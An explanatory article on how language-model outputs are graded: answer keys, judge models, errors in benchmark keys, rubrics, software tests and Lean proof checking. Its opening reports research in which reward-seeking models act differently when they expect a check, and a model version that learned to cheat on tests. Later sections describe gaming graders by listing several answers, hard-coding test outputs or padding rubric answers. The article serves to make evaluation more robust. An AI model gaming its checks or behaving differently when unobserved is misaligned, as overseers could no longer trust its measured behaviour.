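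Later versions might also be better at absorbing or recalling what the documents say. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately explained the results. Their method also gave the expected result for an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. On one coding preference, the difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

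The study covers automatic graders in general and did not isolate the effect of reference answers. It also tested unfinished versions of a model from 2025, so it does not show how often current, released models behave this way. But it identifies a risk that a more accurate verifier would not remove. A reward-seeking model can give correct answers whenever it expects a check and behave differently when it expects no check, or expects the grader to reward something else.

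## Benchmark answer keys, and checks that need no reference answer

Researchers also use answer keys to measure finished models. A grading mistake then makes the measurement of the model's ability less accurate, but doesn't affect its training. Language models can now compare an answer with a key about as reliably as people can, so the quality of the key matters more than it used to.

### Matching an answer to the key

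The researcher gives the tested model a question without answer options, and the model replies in its own words. A second language model, the judge, compares the reply with the answer key.

The judge needs detailed instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used instructions that count "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as a wrong answer for the names of Barack Obama's daughters, although it contains both correct names. This rule blocks the trick of listing several answers, which worked on the medical exam grader. If the key gives a paper's citation count as 120k, 124k is correct because it rounds to the same figure, but 113k is wrong. A third verdict, "not attempted", covers replies such as "I don't know".

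Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this method in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. To show why multiple choice is a poor substitute, they first trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, the model was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Wrong options evidently tend to look different from right ones.

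They then had the model Qwen2.5-7B answer hard problems from MATH and scored its answers in several ways. The table uses Scott's π, a close relative of kappa, to show how well each method agreed with a rule-based comparison to the answer key.

| Scoring method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, as judge, with the key | 0.97 |
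| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Tested model says whether each option is true, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The fourth method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the two methods often gave different results for which problems the model had solved. A method can therefore get the overall accuracy roughly right while misjudging many individual answers.

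Two people graded the answers that four models gave in words to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Small judge models that had the answer key agreed with a person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other, and some larger ones did equally well. Judges without the key did worse, and over 80% of the errors by the strongest ones were wrong answers that they accepted. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% when models had to produce answers instead of choosing them, and several models changed rank.

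This is strong evidence that a language model can apply a key as a person would. The human graders also compared replies with the key, so the result isn't evidence that the keys are right. The study kept only questions that both people thought had a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge with a vague reply or several answers at once.

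### Judges with a wrong reference

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) varied only the reference answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Three people judged each answer. The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers agreed with the human verdicts (Cohen's kappa).

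| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as the reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was nearly useless at judging answers to questions it could not answer itself, unless it had a good reference, in which case it did very well. The reference mattered more than the size of the judge, and Qwen 2.5 7B with a human-written reference could outperform GPT-4o without one.

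The researchers also tested references that people had edited to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the faulty ones. A reference from an unrelated question did not lower agreement (0.50), presumably because the judges could tell that it was irrelevant. When the references were GPT-4o answers that the experts had confirmed as correct, agreement was 0.61. The experts could see the human-written references while grading, which may explain some of the gap between 0.61 and 0.69. Having someone check a model's answers may therefore be nearly as good as having someone write new references.

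Reference answers need checking. GPT-4 wrote the references supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of those references.

### The highest possible score

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's keys is wrong, each question has one right answer, and the judge always follows the key. Then a model's score is:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

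Here a is the model's accuracy on questions with a correct key, and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. A model that answers everything correctly has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e, which is 95% if 5% of the keys are wrong. A model that scores 97% must have matched some of the wrong keys, perhaps because the benchmark was in its training data.

Hard benchmarks are especially prone to such errors because few people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning in physics, closely reviewed 99 of these questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. At that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%.

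In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole benchmark. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. One faulty question is about a model that drafts text and a second model that accepts or rejects each word. It asks how often the second model accepts a word when the two models are identical. In theory the answer is always, but the answer key gave "less than always" on the grounds that different computing routines on a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers.

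The next table shows scores on the text-only questions before and after the revision, for four of the models tested.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

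The errors lowered every model's score considerably but left the order of these four unchanged. They did exaggerate Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2, which was 7.1 points with the errors and 4.9 without them.

Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys. For many, the auditors corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The last two columns leave those questions out. Comparing the overall gains with the gains on revised questions suggests that the auditors changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only set. Some of those changes only repaired notation, but some of the 689 unsettled questions probably have wrong keys too.

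The audit may also overstate the gains, because its method mostly finds errors that lowered the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question and used disagreement with the key as a warning sign. This is an efficient way to find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed questions that at most one model had got right and found two wrong keys in a 28-question exam. But if the models make the same mistake as the key, nothing prompts a review, and their answers are still marked correct.

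### Correct answers missing from the key

A key can also be right but incomplete. The answer to one physics question in Humanity's Last Exam depends on how many cycles of stress a material should survive. The key is based on ten million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that one million is an equally standard choice. A model that uses one million loses the mark, however good its reasoning.

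*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens on trivia questions. Unlike the graders in the answer-matching study, its annotators did not see the key. They looked up the facts themselves and labelled 400 answers from five older systems. About 30% of the answers the benchmark had labelled wrong were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it had labelled right were factually wrong. The keys therefore caused many more false rejections than false acceptances.

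The researchers also built FactForm, a grader that accepts an answer if it matches the key. If the answer doesn't match, a language model compares it with a short note based on Wikipedia. FactForm writes the note from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the evidence. All the graders in the table give scores from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average credit for wrong answers | Average credit withheld from correct answers |
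|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Language model with the key, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Language model with the key, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Language models avoid most of the false rejections that exact matching causes, but the yes-or-no judge still denied correct answers about a fifth of the credit they deserved. FactForm more than halved that loss but gave somewhat more credit to wrong answers. It suits facts that someone has written down, and would help much less with a new research problem.

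### Whether a judge should overrule the key

A judge with knowledge of the subject could in principle detect a wrong key. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct keys with plausible wrong ones. The table gives results for SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Wrong key: rejects the correct answer | Wrong key: accepts an answer that matches it | Right key: rejects that same wrong answer |
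|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 60.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 94.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.8% | 97.3% | 69.4% |

GPT-5 followed the key almost every time, so it rejected nearly all the correct answers when the key was wrong. GPT-4o often seemed to accept an answer only when both the key and its own knowledge supported it. Qwen rejected far fewer correct answers, but it also accepted many wrong answers when the key was right (last column), so much of its apparent independence from the key was probably leniency.

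Lee and colleagues count any departure from the key as a failure, and more explicit instructions did not solve the problem. On a benchmark, a judge that follows the key gives results that others can reproduce, but one that overrules it may be closer to the truth on some questions. A sensible compromise is to have the judge follow the key but report suspected errors in it for a person to review.

### Running the answer

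A program can check some answers without a key by testing whether they meet the task's requirements. For example, the task might be to draw a network of points and lines that contains a loop. A program that looks for a loop will correctly accept a triangle or a square, but a judge that compares answers with a reference triangle may reject the square.

Checks that need no reference answer are most common in software. RealWorld is a specification for a blogging website that comes with its own tests. Some tests send requests to the server and check the data that comes back, and others click through the pages in a browser. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a version written in Lean, a language better known for checking mathematical proofs. This version would look very strange in a line-by-line comparison with a typical one, but the tests apply to it just as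 well.

Tests catch only the errors they check for, though. If a sorting program is tested on three known lists of numbers, it can pass by storing the three sorted lists and returning them without sorting anything. Using random lists prevents that. But if the test checks only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. In the reward-seeking study, one version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat on tests, so such cheating is a practical concern in training.

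Even thorough tests try only some inputs, and they rarely cover qualities such as whether other programmers can understand the code. Tests work best when the requirements are clear and the program is safe to run and takes few resources.

### Rubrics

For explanations, lessons and reports, a researcher can instead write a rubric, a list of points a good answer should cover. A rubric for the ice question might require the answer to state that ice is less dense than water, connect this to floating, and contain no false statements. Answers with many different wordings could meet these requirements, and the pupil who wrote "more dense" would fail the last one.

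*L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language-teaching tasks, used 875 such criteria to judge 48 tasks. The best judge agreed with people on 91.1% of its verdicts, with a kappa of 0.75. The published figures imply that answers met roughly three-quarters of the criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have been right about three-quarters of the time. Kappa is therefore the better measure, and 0.75 is still good. The best judge also saw a reference answer, which shows that criteria and reference answers can be used together.

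Following a rubric is harder when the judge has to assess reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses real students' solutions, describes a trigonometry problem on which experts gave 2 marks out of 14 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 11. In another case the marks were 1 and 7. These cases show that the judge can give a lot of credit for work that an expert considers almost worthless, but not how it does on average, because the researchers chose them for their large disagreement.

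Rubrics also allow their own kind of gaming. If a tutor earns a mark for identifying a pupil's mistake, it can list five possible mistakes and be fairly sure of including the right one. The critic that learned to write far too many criticisms did much the same. A rubric can penalise padding and false statements, but only if its author thinks of this in advance. The author also has to anticipate the good answers, so a novel correct answer can lose marks for leaving out a point it didn't need.

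### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proof allows a much stricter check. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, had no known proof until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released one he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. There was no reference proof to compare it with, and resemblance to earlier failed attempts would have meant little.

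Alpöge wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean code. In Lean, every step must follow from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step, regardless of whether the argument is elegant, familiar or written by a machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. This guards against a bug in any one checker, such as the one found in Lean's own kernel earlier in the year.

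These checks establish that the code proves a certain formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, shows how easily a mismatch can occur. It gives a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false.

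That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author had added the condition that c is positive and smaller than a. Then aⁿ is larger than cⁿ, so the theorem is trivial, and Lean would rightly accept a very short proof that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis existed before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that experts had carefully checked this version, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for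 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, since a changed definition could give the same line of code a different meaning.

Other results are harder to confirm in this way. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily be misled. One paper described on Xena claims to settle a problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

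A valid proof can also leave mathematicians wanting an explanation. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument was still incomplete. The check is enough to establish whether the hypothesis is true, but people still have to judge any explanation of why.

### Work without an exact check

Proof checkers suit mathematics and the parts of software that can be specified precisely. Even the RealWorld website has proofs for only a few properties of its program and relies on ordinary engineering for most of the rest. Less can be specified about a legal opinion, a translation or career advice. Their quality depends partly on judgement, and two good answers can recommend different things.

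Three models from 2025 scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. On the written work, a language model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025). Newer models may grade better, but we would still judge them against the committee's grades, and experienced lawyers can disagree.

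A program can check parts of such work exactly, such as whether a legal opinion cites real cases or whether the figures in a financial report add up. *FinTradeBench* (2026) has its judge compare financial answers with the evidence available at the time instead of with a reference response, which leaves room for a different but well-supported analysis. None of these checks can establish whether the opinion weighs the cases sensibly or the analysis draws the right conclusion.

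For that, researchers usually combine many verdicts from a language model acting as judge with a smaller number from people, and use the human verdicts to correct the judge's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. A comparison that would take 1,000 expert verdicts without a judge would still take at least 500 with such a judge.
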